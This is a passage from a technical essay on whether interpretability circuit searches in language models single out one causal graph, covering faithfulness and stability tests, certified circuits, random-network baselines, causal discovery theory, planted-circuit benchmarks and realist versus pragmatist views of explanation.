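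The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 3 points above the model on half the sentences and 3 points below on the other half would pass, which is the cancellation problem again. A circuit that always scores 0.01 points below the model would fail, so a failure can reflect a very small difference.

Shi and colleagues found that neither circuit was minimal. They could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, and the smaller circuits matched the model about as closely as the published ones.

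They also devised a less strict test of whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% as many edges as the whole model. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary. But a rival circuit could do just as well against random circuits, and the test does not compare the rival with the published circuit.

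### Ablation values, edges and metrics

All of these results depend on the value the experimenter substitutes for a removed component. In the OR model with $p$ equal to one half, the circuit {A} is never wrong if B is set to 0, wrong a quarter of the time if B takes its value from a random input, and wrong half the time if B is set to 1. If the gate were AND, the circuit would never be wrong with B set to 1 and would be wrong most often with B set to 0.

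Shi and colleagues tested whether removing a circuit from GPT-2 small does more damage than removing a random set of edges. When they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence with key words changed, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, on both the indirect-object and later-year tasks. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

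The result also depends on whether the experimenter removes nodes or edges. Suppose M copies A and the output is A + M, but in the proposed circuit A acts only through M. A node-level test keeps A and M with all their arrows, including the direct arrow from A to the output, so it yields the full output of 2A and cannot detect that the circuit omits that arrow. An edge-level test cuts the direct arrow, which leaves an output of A, half the full amount. The difference was large in the Pythia copying circuits. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that common faithfulness measures are not robust to choices in the evaluation.

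The choice of metric can also matter, depending on how severe the intervention is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. The paper swapped some internal values between two images in both networks and measured how well their outputs agreed. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three metrics all gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99. At 50%, the share of matching answers was 0.674, while a metric based on the full output probabilities gave 0.578, a gap too large to be sampling error.

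The settings of a circuit search can change which circuit it finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran seven versions of a search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using EAP-IG and related gradient-based methods. On the later-year task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they were about equally good by this measure. But one of the six had 10 edges and another had 28, and the two shared only 3.

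This is a good example of several circuits that fit equally well. The same paper's results for the other two tasks are less useful here because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they mostly fail to explain it.

### Stability under new data

Shi and colleagues take the circuit as given in their tests. Méloux and colleagues asked whether a search would return the same circuit from slightly different data. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and changed the prompts in three ways. The overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

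| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Outputs that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 56.1% | 44% |
| Draw new prompts of the same kind | 79.0% | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 79.9% | 15% |

Part of the instability comes from the model. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each sentence. An edge's effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. The faster gradient estimates varied by more than their average size, so the approximation added noise.

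The ranking in the table is hard to explain. Two new samples should differ about as much as two resamples of the same prompts, but the resampled circuits agreed much less. Méloux and colleagues suggest that changes in wording affect the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the choice of particular edges. The averages may also not be comparable, because one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, had no paraphrased prompts.

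In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters, as if the search were alternating between distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign of non-identifiability. This is suggestive, but a noisy search can return different circuits even when only one fits the evidence perfectly. Conversely, a search with a fixed rule for breaking ties can return the same circuit every time even when several fit.

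### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani and colleagues try to remove the instability instead of measuring it. Their method can be added to any circuit search that ignores the order of the examples. It works as follows:

1. A program deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and runs the search on what is left. It does this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time.
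2. For each component, which may be a neuron or an edge, it counts how often the search included it.
3. It certifies a component as "in" if the probability of inclusion is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if the probability of exclusion is. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The theorem says that, with a chosen level of confidence, the certified decisions stay the same for every dataset within $r$ edits of the original. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

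$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula follows from a bound on the effect of dataset edits. If two datasets differ by $r$ edits, the random deletions remove all the affected examples with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the search runs on the same data in both cases. So the probability that it includes a given component can differ between the datasets by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If this probability is above $\tau$ for one dataset, it is above one half for the other as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least $1.5-\tau$.

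The guarantee is often narrow. Anani and colleagues' default settings for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to only one image. With the same threshold, a radius of 59 requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

The theorem as stated is also slightly too strong. The bound shows that most runs would still include the component, but not that the probability of inclusion would still exceed $\tau$. Suppose a search includes a neuron whenever at least one of six particular images remains after the deletions. With the default settings, the probability of inclusion is $1-0.6^6$, or about 0.953, which is just enough to certify the neuron. If someone removes one of the six images, the probability falls to 0.922, and the method would abstain.

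The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit used 12.9% of the edges, while the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit used 30%, and both had perfect accuracy. This suggests that many of the edges EAP-IG normally selects are unnecessary for the task.

The image results are weaker evidence of a faithful circuit. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full network was 7% accurate, so the circuits may be useful, but they don't reproduce what the network does. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of the one type of object it was for, so a circuit that always named that object would score 100%.

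The theorem also covers only changes to the dataset, not changes to the search method, the ablation or the number of components to keep. Two different searches could produce certified circuits that share no components.

### What Certified Interventional Fidelity guarantees

Asiaee's July 2026 paper deals with a more basic uncertainty, which arises because a faithfulness score is an average over a finite number of experiments. Researchers often watch the average as results come in and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of experiments in advance, because each extra check gives them another chance to stop on a lucky result.

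Asiaee's method requires the researcher to declare the inputs, the distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. It then computes a confidence interval for the average score after every experiment. These intervals are "anytime-valid", meaning that with 95% probability all of them contain the true average, however many experiments the researcher runs. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the lower end of the interval passes a target such as 0.90.

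This protection widens the margin of error. After 2,000 experiments, a standard bound for a fixed sample size gives a margin of about 0.03 either way, and the simplest anytime-valid version gives 0.07. Asiaee also uses a more efficient version based on betting. For each possible value of the average, a program simulates a gambler who bets against it. The program rules out the value if the gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the value is correct. When the scores vary little, this gives much narrower intervals.

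Asiaee applied the method to five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. He ran the model on an altered sentence, copied in the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original logit difference returned. Using the betting intervals, he certified a recovery of at least 0.90 for every circuit within 118 experiments. The smallest circuit, which consisted of three name movers, needed 110.

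The five certificates don't conflict, because each is a claim about one circuit's score. They also show that a high score can reveal little about the rest of a mechanism. The name movers' activations from the original sentence already contain what the earlier heads computed, so copying them restores the answer without showing how the model computed it.

The declared interventions determine what the certificate means. In the digit experiment, several simplified networks passed the 0.90 target when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped. At 50%, the best of them scored 0.689. Researchers can concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, because the method reweights the results to match the declared distribution. If they test many circuits and report the best, they need wider intervals to account for the selection. Asiaee says the method solves an estimation problem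 but does not settle identification.

### Comparison with random networks

A high score is also less impressive if the same search produces one from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this. A researcher makes $B$ randomised versions of the network, runs the whole search on each, and scores the resulting explanations in the same way as the original. The p-value is

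$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as high as the observed one}}{B+1}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real network as one of the draws. If the real network were no different from the random ones, each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to have the highest score.

With $B = 20$ random networks, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them scores as high as the real one. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches or beats the real one, $p$ rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, and $p$ stays below 0.05 as long as no more than four of them match or beat the real one.

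The paper applied the test to probes, not to circuits. In BERT, an older language model, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on randomised versions of the model. The probes could beat guessing by using information already present in the words, so that comparison overstated what the model contributed.

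The choice of comparison network determines which explanation the test can rule out. Randomising every weight shows whether training matters. Randomising one block shows whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained model shows whether it depends on later training. None of these comparisons tests the proposed circuit against a rival circuit in the trained network.

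### The tests applied to the OR model

The table shows how the three circuits that reproduce the OR model's output perform on tests that give a definite result. The first row comes from the papers, and the other rows follow from the definitions of the tests. Causal scrubbing uses random replacement values, and the other tests replace excluded nodes with zero.

| Test | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
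| Plain faithfulness | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equivalence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Certified fidelity of at least 0.90, without interventions on A or B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independence | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Causal scrubbing | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The equivalence test has to ignore ties, since otherwise the network would fail when compared with itself. The independence test has to use the output as the score. If it used accuracy, the full network's score would always be 1. A constant is independent of everything, so all three circuits would pass.

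Stability depends on how the search breaks ties. A program that looks for the smallest faithful circuit and breaks ties alphabetically returns {A} from any dataset that includes an input of 1, so Anani and colleagues' method would certify A as in the circuit and B as out. A program that breaks ties in reverse order would lead the method to certify the opposite, with an equally strong guarantee. If the program breaks ties at random, each node appears in about half of the runs, so the method abstains on both and returns an empty circuit. That circuit doesn't work, but the abstentions show that the search doesn't consistently favor either node.

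The comparison with random networks can't distinguish {A} from {B} either. Random versions of such a small network would often copy X by chance, so suppose that both pathways perform the same harder computation. If none of 20 random networks yields a circuit as accurate as {A}, then $p$ is 0.048. {B} has the same accuracy as {A}, so it has the same p-value.

Circuits {A} and {B} can therefore both be faithful, stable and statistically significant. The tests that reject {A} are the ones that let B vary or leave it running after removing A. Combining these tests with a preference for small circuits still may not lead to the right one. Independence rejects {A} and {B} because a working pathway remains outside each circuit, and minimality rejects {A, B} because either pathway can be removed. A researcher who required both criteria would reject every circuit in this network, including the complete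 one.

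## Tests that separate rival graphs

Judging each circuit separately can leave several candidates standing, or none if the criteria are strict. To find out whether the evidence singles out one graph, researchers have to compare the candidates with each other, which means finding experiments on which they predict different results. No established protocol for neural networks covers the whole comparison. The following procedure is a synthesis of ideas from causal discovery, circuit search and the reporting rules in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

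1. Before looking at any results, fix the nodes, the inputs, the permitted interventions, the class of graphs, the error measure and a tolerance $t$.
2. List rivals by running several searches, with different seeds, different ablation values and a penalty for reusing edges. Keep every graph that fits the ordinary runs within the tolerance.
3. For each pair of rivals, work out what each predicts under the permitted interventions, and look for an intervention on which their predictions differ by more than $2t$.
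4. Run that intervention on the full network and discard every rival whose prediction misses the result by more than $t$.
5. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining rivals, or until the budget runs out.
6. Report every survivor, along with the interventions tried.

Step 3 uses a factor of two because two predictions that are both within $t$ of the network's result must be within $2t$ of each other. If they are further apart, at least one of them has to fail.

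The choice of inputs in step 1 matters because the sentence that supplies the patched values partly defines the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example from indirect object identification. If the altered sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which a different circuit may perform.

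*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sketches a Bayesian approach. A researcher assigns a probability to each explanation, updates the probabilities after each experiment, and chooses the next experiment to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. If several explanations fit equally well, the probability stays spread across them, so the tie is visible in the result.

### Five models with the same behaviour

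The table below applies the procedure to five constructed models. In each, the input X is 0 or 1, node A copies X, and the output Y equals X on every ordinary run. The models differ in how they compute B and Y. The last four columns give the results when X is 1.

| Model | B | Y | Y under do(A=0) | Y under do(B=0) | Y under do(A=0, B=1) | B under do(A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
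| 2 | X | A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | X | A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | X | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A | A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model 2 is the OR model. Models 2 and 3 have the same arrows and differ only in the gate, so the table contains five causal models but only four directed acyclic graphs (DAGs).

Suppose a researcher ablates A and B one at a time and watches the output. This identifies model 2, the only one where neither ablation changes the output, but it can't distinguish model 1 from model 3 or model 4 from model 5. In models 1 and 3, both nodes look necessary, although model 1 is a chain and model 3 has two parallel branches. In models 4 and 5, only A looks necessary, so the researcher would probably leave B out of the circuit. That is correct for model 4 but wrong for model 5, where B can switch the output on by itself.

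Setting A to 0 and B to 1 together distinguishes the chain from the AND gate, and model 4 from model 5. In the chain, B is the last step before the output, so restoring B restores the output. The AND gate's output stays off because it also requires A. In model 5, setting B to 1 turns the output on, while in model 4 it has no effect because no other component takes B as input.

Mueller's advice to switch inactive components on, as well as active ones off, also works here as an alternative to the joint intervention. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 gives an output of 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 3, while forcing B to 1 gives an output of 0 in model 4 and 1 in model 5. A researcher can also measure B while ablating A, since B falls to 0 only if it gets its value from A.

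Recording B as well as Y reduces the number of experiments needed. When X is 1, the two single ablations are enough to separate all five models if the researcher records both. If the researcher records only Y, each experiment gives a single 0 or 1, so two experiments have at most four possible outcomes and can't separate five models. With only Y recorded and all five models equally likely beforehand, ablating A leaves 3.4 models on average, because it usually rules out only model 2. Ablating B leaves 2.6 on average, so it is the better first experiment.

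The procedure's weak point is that the list of rivals may be incomplete. If A copies X, B copies either X or A, and Y depends only on A and B, then eight models, not five, give the right output on ordinary runs. One of the missing three has B = A and Y = A AND B. When X is 1, its outputs under the three interventions in the table are 0, 0 and 0, the same as for model 3. If this were the true model, a researcher who had listed only the original five would be left with only model 3 and would wrongly accept it. Measuring B under do(A=0) would expose the mistake, because B would be 0, whereas model 3 predicts 1.

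Another missing model has B = A and Y = A. No intervention on A and B can distinguish it from model 4 through the output, because neither model uses B to compute the output. This doesn't affect claims about what produces the output, but to test whether A feeds B, the researcher has to observe B.

### What causal discovery theory guarantees

Causal discovery has a general account of which graphs an experiment can separate. Without interventions, two DAGs are Markov equivalent when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders with unconnected parents. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extended this criterion to interventions. Setting a node cuts the arrows into it, since its usual causes no longer determine its value. They proved that two DAGs remain equivalent exactly when they are Markov equivalent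 and, for each group of nodes an experiment sets, they still join the same pairs once the arrows into that group are cut.

The chain X → M → Y, the reversed chain X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y are Markov equivalent. An intervention on M leaves only M → Y in the chain, only M → X in the reversed chain and both arrows in the fork, so it separates all three. An intervention on X separates the chain from the other two graphs but can't separate those two from each other.

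The theorem requires each node to be left alone in at least one experiment. If there are two variables and every experiment sets $X_1$, the experiments can't distinguish "$X_2$ causes $X_1$" from "there is no connection", because setting $X_1$ removes any arrow from $X_2$ to $X_1$.

Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values can occur, which is false in a deterministic network. The five models violate this assumption because every node always equals X. Their ordinary records are therefore identical, although the theorem implies that such records should distinguish their four DAGs, which all join different pairs of nodes. The theorem also groups models by their arrows and not their functions, so it puts models 2 and 3 in the same class, although a single ablation separates them. Hauser and Bühlmann conjecture that their result holds even when some combinations never occur.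 Even so, the result describes everything a graph allows, and one particular network can have far more ties.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that about $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough to find the whole graph of $N$ variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them. If each can randomise only one, the number rises to $N-1$.

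The logarithm comes from testing many pairs at once. An experiment that randomises exactly one of two variables tests the direction of influence between them. One that randomises neither tests whether they are connected at all, and one that randomises both reveals nothing about the pair. If eight variables are numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary, three experiments can randomise those with a 1 in the first, second and third digit respectively. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a test of direction. A fourth experiment with no intervention tests which pairs are connected.

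For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the formula gives 8 experiments, compared with 143 if each randomises a single head. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the case where each experiment can randomise at most $k$ variables:

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

Randomising at most 8 heads at a time takes 44 experiments. That might be a sensible compromise, because the 8-experiment design randomises about half the heads at once, and the network may not behave recognisably in that state.

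These numbers can guide the design of experiments, but they may not hold for neural networks. The proof assumes that each experiment supplies unlimited data, that there are no hidden common causes, and that every independence in the data comes from the graph. A graph of only attention heads has hidden common causes because it leaves out the input and the MLP blocks, which affect many heads. Determinism in the network violates the independence assumption.

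Randomising a head restores some of the missing variation. But the other heads are still deterministic, so separating a direct edge from an indirect one still requires holding the nodes in between fixed, as path patching does. Ablation also isn't the same as randomisation, a point Eberhardt and colleagues make about genes, which biologists can suppress more easily than they can randomise. Zero ablation is like suppressing a gene. Giving each head its value from a separate random input is much closer to what the theorem requires.

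A circuit hypothesis usually specifies a model, and testing a given model requires less than discovering a graph from scratch. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem. Its example is an engineer who designs an electronic circuit in a simulator, builds it, and wants to check the simulator's predictions by fixing some voltages or cutting some wires. The engineer knows the graph from the layout but doesn't know whether the real device behaves as the model predicts. An interpretability researcher is in a similar position, but gets the graph from the network's code.

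For a known graph of $n$ nodes, a number of interventions proportional to $\log n$, with roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each, is provably enough to test a model against the system it describes. The test accepts the model with probability at least two thirds if the model is exactly right, and rejects it with the same probability if some intervention would make the model and the system differ by more than $\varepsilon$. This standard is demanding because it covers the worst possible intervention, not only an average one.

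The result also assumes discrete variables, each with only a few parents. A head in GPT-2 small's last layer takes input from 132 earlier heads as well as the MLP blocks. Acharya and colleagues study the related tasks of learning a model and comparing two unknown ones. They show that for some graphs with up to $d$ parents per node, two possible values for each node and no hidden common causes, the number of interventions needed grows at least in proportion to $2^{d-2}\log n$. With 132 parents, the first factor alone is about $10^{39}$. The theory doesn't guarantee that a real network is easier than this worst case, though it may be much easier.

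### Networks with a planted circuit

Since theory gives no guarantee, researchers can check a method on networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLP blocks.

One program compiled with Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP block, so the compiled network also has two components that do nothing. The correct circuit is therefore unambiguous, and any search result that includes either idle component is wrong.

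Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. A method could therefore do well on them and fail on a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) aims for more realistic networks by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Of its 86 networks, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

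Their starting point was interchange intervention training. A program makes the same interchange in the target algorithm and the network, then adjusts the network's weights until the outputs agree. The weakness of this method is that it never intervenes on the components outside the intended circuit. Suppose the target is $3x + 2$, and the network has three nodes:

$$h_1 = 3x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = -x, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + 2.$$

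If $h_1$ is the planted node, every interchange on it gives the right result, because the other two cancel. But if $x$ is 1 and $h_2$ takes its value from an input of 5, the output changes from 5 to 9, so the supposedly idle nodes are part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping a component outside the circuit. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of interchange on every validation example. In models trained without the penalty, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

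This makes the planted circuit a much better reference answer, but only for the inputs in the task. Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may vary on other inputs and can contribute a constant to the output. An ablation that replaces this constant with zero could damage a correct circuit.

Comparisons between search methods became much more decisive once the correct circuits were known. ACDC, which prunes edges by patching them, beat a method that learns which nodes to keep, and the difference was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.0004$).

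Mueller and colleagues include a planted indirect-object circuit in MIB alongside four ordinary language models. They score each method by the probability that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit, so guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
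| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, best version on the planted circuit | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each edge exactly gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. So a method whose circuits reproduce a model's behaviour well may still find the wrong edges, although the two columns come from different networks. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because noise alone would move the score towards 0.5, not below it. Small differences in the planted-circuit column don't mean much, because the random rankings averaged 0.44 over three tries.

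Benchmarks with planted circuits can show that a method found the wrong graph, but they have one reference answer per network, so they don't test whether a method can detect when several graphs fit equally well. Mueller proposed deliberately building toy models with redundant causes, and the five models above would make a small test set of this kind. Given only ordinary runs, a method should report that all five models fit. Single ablations distinguish one model from the rest and leave the other four in two tied pairs. A method that picked a single model at either stage would fail the test.

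Such a test also needs a definition of a correct answer. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the program from the weights of a compiled transformer. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, but over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, which they count as valid. Functional equivalence is too weak a criterion for a circuit hypothesis, since the five models are also functionally equivalent to each other, though it is reasonable if the aim is a program that does the same job. A stricter test would be to compile the recovered program and check whether it responds to interventions in the same way as the original transformer.

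### Rewriting a network without changing its function

Another test is to change a network without changing any of its outputs, then check whether the reported circuit changes only as it should. This works on any trained model, even if nobody knows its circuits. The test is proposed here and is not established.

Splitting an attention head in two is a simple example. Lindner and colleagues write the output of an attention layer as a sum over its heads:

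$$\mathrm{MHA}(x) = \sum_i A^i x\, W_{OV}^i.$$

Here $A^i$ contains head $i$'s attention weights, and $W_{OV}^i$ is the matrix that determines what the head writes. Because the heads simply add up, one can replace a head with two copies that attend in the same way, and multiply what they write by $c$ and $1-c$:

$$A x W_{OV} = A x\,(c\,W_{OV}) + A x\,\big((1-c)\,W_{OV}\big).$$

The sum is the same for every input and every value of $c$, but ablation results vary. Suppose the original head directly adds 4 to the logit difference, and a search keeps every head with a direct effect of at least 3 in either direction.

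| Network | Direct effects | Heads the search keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | The head |
| Split with $c = 0.5$ | 2 and 2 | Neither |
| Split with $c = 3$ | 12 and −8 | Both, one of them as a "negative" head |

The search returns three different explanations for networks that compute the same function through the same attention pattern. In the second row it misses the mechanism entirely, and in the third it finds two opposing heads where one would be enough.

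Rewriting a network so that one part appears as two copies changes its computation graph, so the reported circuit should change too. Once the researcher merges the copies, the graphs that survive the tests should match those that survived for the original network. If they don't, the result depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write the network.

Adding an attention head that outputs zero should not change the circuit. Swapping the positions of two heads in the same layer should only swap their names in the circuit, and a check for this would catch a search that breaks ties alphabetically. Rotating the residual stream tests whether the result depends on the choice of basis.

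A circuit can pass these checks and still be wrong. A search that always returned an empty circuit would pass all of them, so they are most useful together with planted circuits.

### The size of the search

Researchers can rarely list every rival graph. Ten components in ten different layers have 45 possible arrows between them, which gives $2^{45}$ graphs, or about 35 trillion, without counting different functions at the nodes.

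A clever algorithm may not avoid the problem either. In one simple network, an input of 1 switches on four nodes. Three OR gates read nodes 1 and 2, nodes 2 and 3, and nodes 3 and 4, and the output is 1 only if all three gates are on. If an experimenter sets the nodes outside a circuit to zero, the circuit works when it keeps at least one input to each gate. The smallest working circuits are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. With more nodes and gates, finding the smallest one is known in computer science as the hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

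Finding an experiment that separates two rival graphs can be NP-hard. If the graphs use different logical formulas for the output, the researcher needs a setting of the nodes on which the formulas disagree, and the satisfiability problem is a special case of this search. Failing to find a separating intervention in a large network is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

These are worst cases, and trained networks may have structure that makes them easier. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, which builds a set of components by repeatedly adding the one with the largest further effect. This should work well when contributions add up. In the OR model, though, ablating either node alone has no effect, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing either first. Testing all pairs would find them but could still miss redundancy among larger groups.

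### Interventions outside the normal range

The five models assign the same values to every node on every ordinary run, so only an experiment that creates an unfamiliar state can separate them. The intervention that separated models 1 and 3 put the network in a state that never occurs by itself, with A at 0 and B at 1. This alone is not a reason to dismiss the result as irrelevant to how the network normally works, and the main question is how unfamiliar the state needs to be.

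Some interventions change activations more than necessary. Mueller repeats an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the pair never reaches, so even mean ablation, which seems mild, creates an impossible state. Suppose the pair is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and a later neuron outputs 1 if the sum of their squares is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On ordinary runs the sum is always 1, so the later neuron always outputs 1. Mean ablation changes the sum to 0 and switches the neuron off. The computation graph does contain an arrow from the pair to the later neuron, but that arrow carries no information about the input in normal use.

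Patching in the pair's values from another real input would avoid this, because the result would still lie on the circle. Mueller and colleagues use such values in MIB for this reason. However, this only keeps each component's value normal, and interventions such as do(A=0, B=1) can still combine normal values in a new way.

It therefore makes sense to start with the separating experiment that disturbs the network least. New inputs are the best option when they exist, because two nodes that match on every sentence in a narrow test set may differ on other sentences, and running one of those can replace an intervention. If no such input turns up, reading an internal node during a single patch disturbs the network less than a joint patch does. Reading B while A is set to 0 is enough to separate model 1 from model 3. If a joint patch is the only option, repeating it with values from several inputs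 shows whether the result depends on one unusual combination.

### When rivals almost tie

In the five models, every prediction is 0 or 1, so a single run can refute a rival. Published circuits only approximate a network, so the tolerance $t$ has to allow for some error. The indirect-object circuit misses the full model's average logit difference by 0.46. If a researcher set $t$ to 0.46, they would need an intervention on which two rivals' predictions differ by more than 0.92 to be sure of eliminating one.

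A test can still favor one circuit when the gap between the predictions is smaller, but the result isn't convincing. Suppose two circuits predict logit differences of 2.1 and 2.3 after an intervention, and the network gives 2.7. The first misses by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, so only the second passes if the tolerance is between those values. With a tolerance of 0.65 both would pass, and with 0.35 both would fail. Neither circuit explains the result well, and both miss by more than the 0.2 difference between their predictions.

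More data helps only when sampling noise is the problem. In the test from Acharya and colleagues, halving $\varepsilon$, the smallest error the test is guaranteed to detect, roughly quadruples the number of samples needed for each intervention. A model that is wrong by less than $\varepsilon$ may pass or fail, and almost every circuit hypothesis is slightly wrong in this sense. Researchers could report each surviving circuit's largest error next to the largest disagreement they found between surviving circuits, so that readers can see whether the experiments separated the circuits or only ranked them.

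## Which claims need a unique graph

When several circuits fit the results of every experiment researchers have the resources to run, the researchers have to decide how much it matters that they can't single one out. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem, and interpretability researchers have taken up three of their positions. Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. Pragmatists hold that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Pluralists hold that several explanations can be right for different purposes.

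### The realist's premises

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a detailed case for realism. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A network that generalises to new data has learned structure from its training data, and this structure produces its outputs.
2. That structure has an ideal description, which they call the ur-explanation.
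3. A researcher's explanation is good to the extent that its steps match the ur-explanation. Matching outputs are not enough.
4. Researchers can recognise a match, because a badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to keep predicting the network's activations, including under intervention.

The third premise is stricter than circuit faithfulness, which compares only outputs. For example, one program may sort a list by swapping neighbours, and another by sorting each half and merging the results. Both return the same list, but a description of the first program's steps would be wrong for the second.

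The fourth premise adapts the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made for science in general. GPS navigation works because engineers use the predictions of relativity, and its success would be a remarkable coincidence if relativity were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice. A network's success on new data suggests that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world, and an explanation's success in predicting activations suggests that the explanation corresponds to the network's internal structure.

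This second use is harder to defend when incompatible explanations succeed equally well. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched, two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed every interchange intervention. If the ur-explanation is unique, at most one of them can match it completely, so the other's success is a coincidence of the kind that is unlikely according to the argument. Success is better evidence for what the successful explanations share than for how they differ. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

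Realists can reasonably blame some of these cases on a weak test. Three circuits pass the plain faithfulness test in the OR model even though we know how the model works, so finding many circuits that pass such a test is poor evidence against realism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as something realists need, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm until the evidence singles it out. On this view, realists have the most reason to run experiments that distinguish rival graphs.

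### Prediction and control as the standard

Pragmatists reject the third premise and judge explanations by their usefulness. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing test tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. Researchers would then measure progress by behaviour on those tasks rather than by internal scores, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. Their case is strongest when a decision doesn't depend on which circuit is correct. For example, if monitors built on two rival circuits catch the same harmful outputs, choosing between the circuits doesn't improve safety. Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly by arguing that it allows prediction and control.

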